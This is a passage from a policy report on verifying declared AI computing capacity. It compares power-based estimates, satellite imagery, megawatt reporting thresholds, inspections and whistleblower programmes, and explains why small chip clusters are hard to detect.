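The agreement is partly luck, because the site mainly uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips. At Epoch AI's weight of 0.67, it would take just over a million of them to make 700,000 H100e. Other chips would give very different answers for the same 1.1 gigawatts:

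| Chips assumed | Watts per H100e, whole site | H100e in 1.1 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 2,600 | 420,000 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,430 | 770,000 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 960 | 1.15 million |
| Google's mix in Omaha, September 2026 | 1,430–1,790 | 620,000–770,000 |
| Google's mix in Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 520–660 | 1.7–2.1 million |

The A100 row assumes that a 400-watt A100 needs the same proportion of extra power as an H100. The last two rows use figures from Epoch AI's page *Google Omaha*, which covers a Nebraska data center site with several generations of Google's TPUs. The page lists 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment alone, and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. IT power would rise by two-thirds and capacity 4.5-fold. The table gives ranges for Omaha because Epoch AI estimates that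 cooling and other overheads bring total power to 20–50% above IT power across the sites it tracks.

The highest figure in the table is five times the lowest, so an authority can use electricity use to detect a badly wrong declaration, but it can't confirm a declaration unless it also knows which chips are installed. If a company declared H100s but had installed GB200s, its electricity use could match the declaration while its capacity was 50% higher.

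Figures in megawatts can be ambiguous, as computing rates are when they don't specify dense or sparse. The table assumes that New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts covers the whole site. If it covered only the computing equipment, every estimate would be 20–50% higher. Power consumption also differs from capacity, because data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average. A metered average of 770 megawatts would therefore be consistent with a capacity anywhere from 960 to 1,280 megawatts.

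Outside observers have to estimate even a site's power. Epoch AI does this by combining satellite images with permits and company statements, according to its *Methodology*. Cooling equipment is the main clue in the images, because a modern AI data centre needs rows of large fans outside or on the roof. Analysts count the fans and measure their diameter. But the result can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn, Epoch AI's researchers told the technology site TechSpot.

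Satellites are better at finding large sites than at measuring them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 American sites in its database at launch had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide, or a sixth. By September 2026 the database covered 44%. An authority could not simply adopt the method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public documentation doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

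Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection. Power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm.

### Megawatts as the reporting unit

Since power is easier to observe than chips, a law could set its threshold in megawatts instead of H100e. Data centres already have electricity meters, and a developer has to arrange a grid connection long before any chips arrive. The rule also wouldn't need a table of chip weights or a decision about number formats.

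As chips improve, a fixed threshold in H100e covers smaller and smaller installations, while a fixed threshold in megawatts exempts installations with more and more computing capacity. At Omaha's ratios, a threshold of 100 megawatts of IT power would correspond to 84,000 H100e in 2026 and 229,000 in late 2028.

That drift would suit a regulator who wants to track the biggest sites without rewriting the rule every year. It would be a serious fault in a rule meant to find hardware that can complete a given training run within a month, because such hardware would need less power every year and eventually fall below the threshold. The draft treaty could not use megawatts at all, because many ordinary businesses use more power than sixteen H100s do.

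Power use is also measured for a whole building, while the duty to report usually falls on whoever controls the chips. A company renting space in five data centres might not have its own electricity meter in any of them. A site's total also includes its ordinary servers, so a large web-hosting centre could exceed the threshold without any AI chips.

Since 2024, the EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use every year. At Omaha's 2026 ratio, 500 kilowatts is about 420 H100e, far below the US order's threshold. The requirement covers data centres of every kind, so the reports are a poor register of AI hardware. But an authority could compare them with the declarations it receives and ask about any large site that appears only in the energy reports.

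Such questions are the mildest response that Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous evidence. The authority could then investigate the site more closely, ask for more intrusive access, and in extreme cases demand that the owner switch off the cluster during the investigation. Megawatts work better as a reason to ask questions than as the unit in which holders declare capacity.

### Inspections

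An inspector inside a data centre can identify the chip models, count servers and read serial numbers, so the error in measuring a declared site's capacity can be close to zero. Inspectors don't need to see the owner's AI models or data. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership much less sensitive than declarations of use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

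An inspection is accurate only for the day it takes place. In the Malaysian case, an inspector who visited during the right weeks would have found all 2,400 H100s at the site listed in the paperwork. Repeated visits at random times would help, as would cameras that reveal any tampering. Baker and colleagues also write that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit facilities during construction to make sure that the finished building has no hidden rooms.

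Undeclared sites are harder to check because inspectors need a reason to visit one. They would depend on satellite images, suppliers' records or a tip, and Baker and colleagues class inspections for hidden clusters as a supplement that a determined state could evade. Inspections require no new technology, but they do require legal access and enough inspectors. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what BIS can investigate in China.

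### Whistleblowers

A hidden data centre still needs people to build it, supply it, maintain it and pay its bills. Baker and colleagues propose formal programmes to encourage these people to report violations. Employees would regularly visit an office run by the inspectors, so that a visit wouldn't reveal who had reported something. Inspectors could show them the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their work and ask whether these are true.

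Nobody can estimate this method's error rate, because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Those numbers could fall as companies automate more of the work, though Baker and colleagues expect some people would still build and maintain the data centres.

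Financial rewards may encourage people to report violations. Grunewald and Fist recommend a programme modelled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which rewards people who report financial violations and has helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. They would also let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. A bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate in April 2025 proposed a reward programme of this kind for export controls. Rewards can attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

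Among the methods they examine, this is one of the quickest to introduce. It also makes the others harder to defeat, because anyone falsifying a register or a meter reading may need accomplices who could report the fraud.

### Why a lower line is harder to check

Baker and colleagues limit their study to computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips, and suggest that a practical scheme might begin at hundreds of thousands. One reason is that many methods rely on sampling and approximation, so a small violation can fall within the margin of error. At New Carlisle, a 1% error amounts to 7,000 H100e, more than 400 times the treaty's threshold.

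The same problem exists for the world as a whole. Suppose registers, inspections and satellite images together accounted for 99% of the 15 million H100e that existed at the start of 2026. The missing 1% would be 150,000 H100e, enough for two clusters at the US order's threshold. Each would draw about 70 megawatts, which would give an authority a good chance of noticing it. The same 150,000 H100e could instead form more than 8,000 clusters just above the treaty's line, each using no more electricity than a small block of flats.

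Even training a large language model can use a modest amount of electricity. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or what about 125 households use.

Whistleblowers are also less useful for small clusters, since one or two people may be enough to run two servers. The authority would have to replace these methods with more intrusive ones, such as entering ordinary offices and university departments or tracking every sale of a powerful chip. A set of 100 high-end gaming cards matches 33 H100s, so Baker and colleagues conclude that checking how anyone uses tens of AI chips would require making sure nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. The register would then have to include consumer products, and shops would have to record who bought them.

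An authority could accept less certainty about small holders' declarations. Tax offices audit only some returns, and a similar system of random inspections and substantial fines would probably persuade most universities and companies to declare their chips honestly. These measures would be much less effective against the few people who wanted to conceal a prohibited training run, and the treaty's threshold is so low because of those people.
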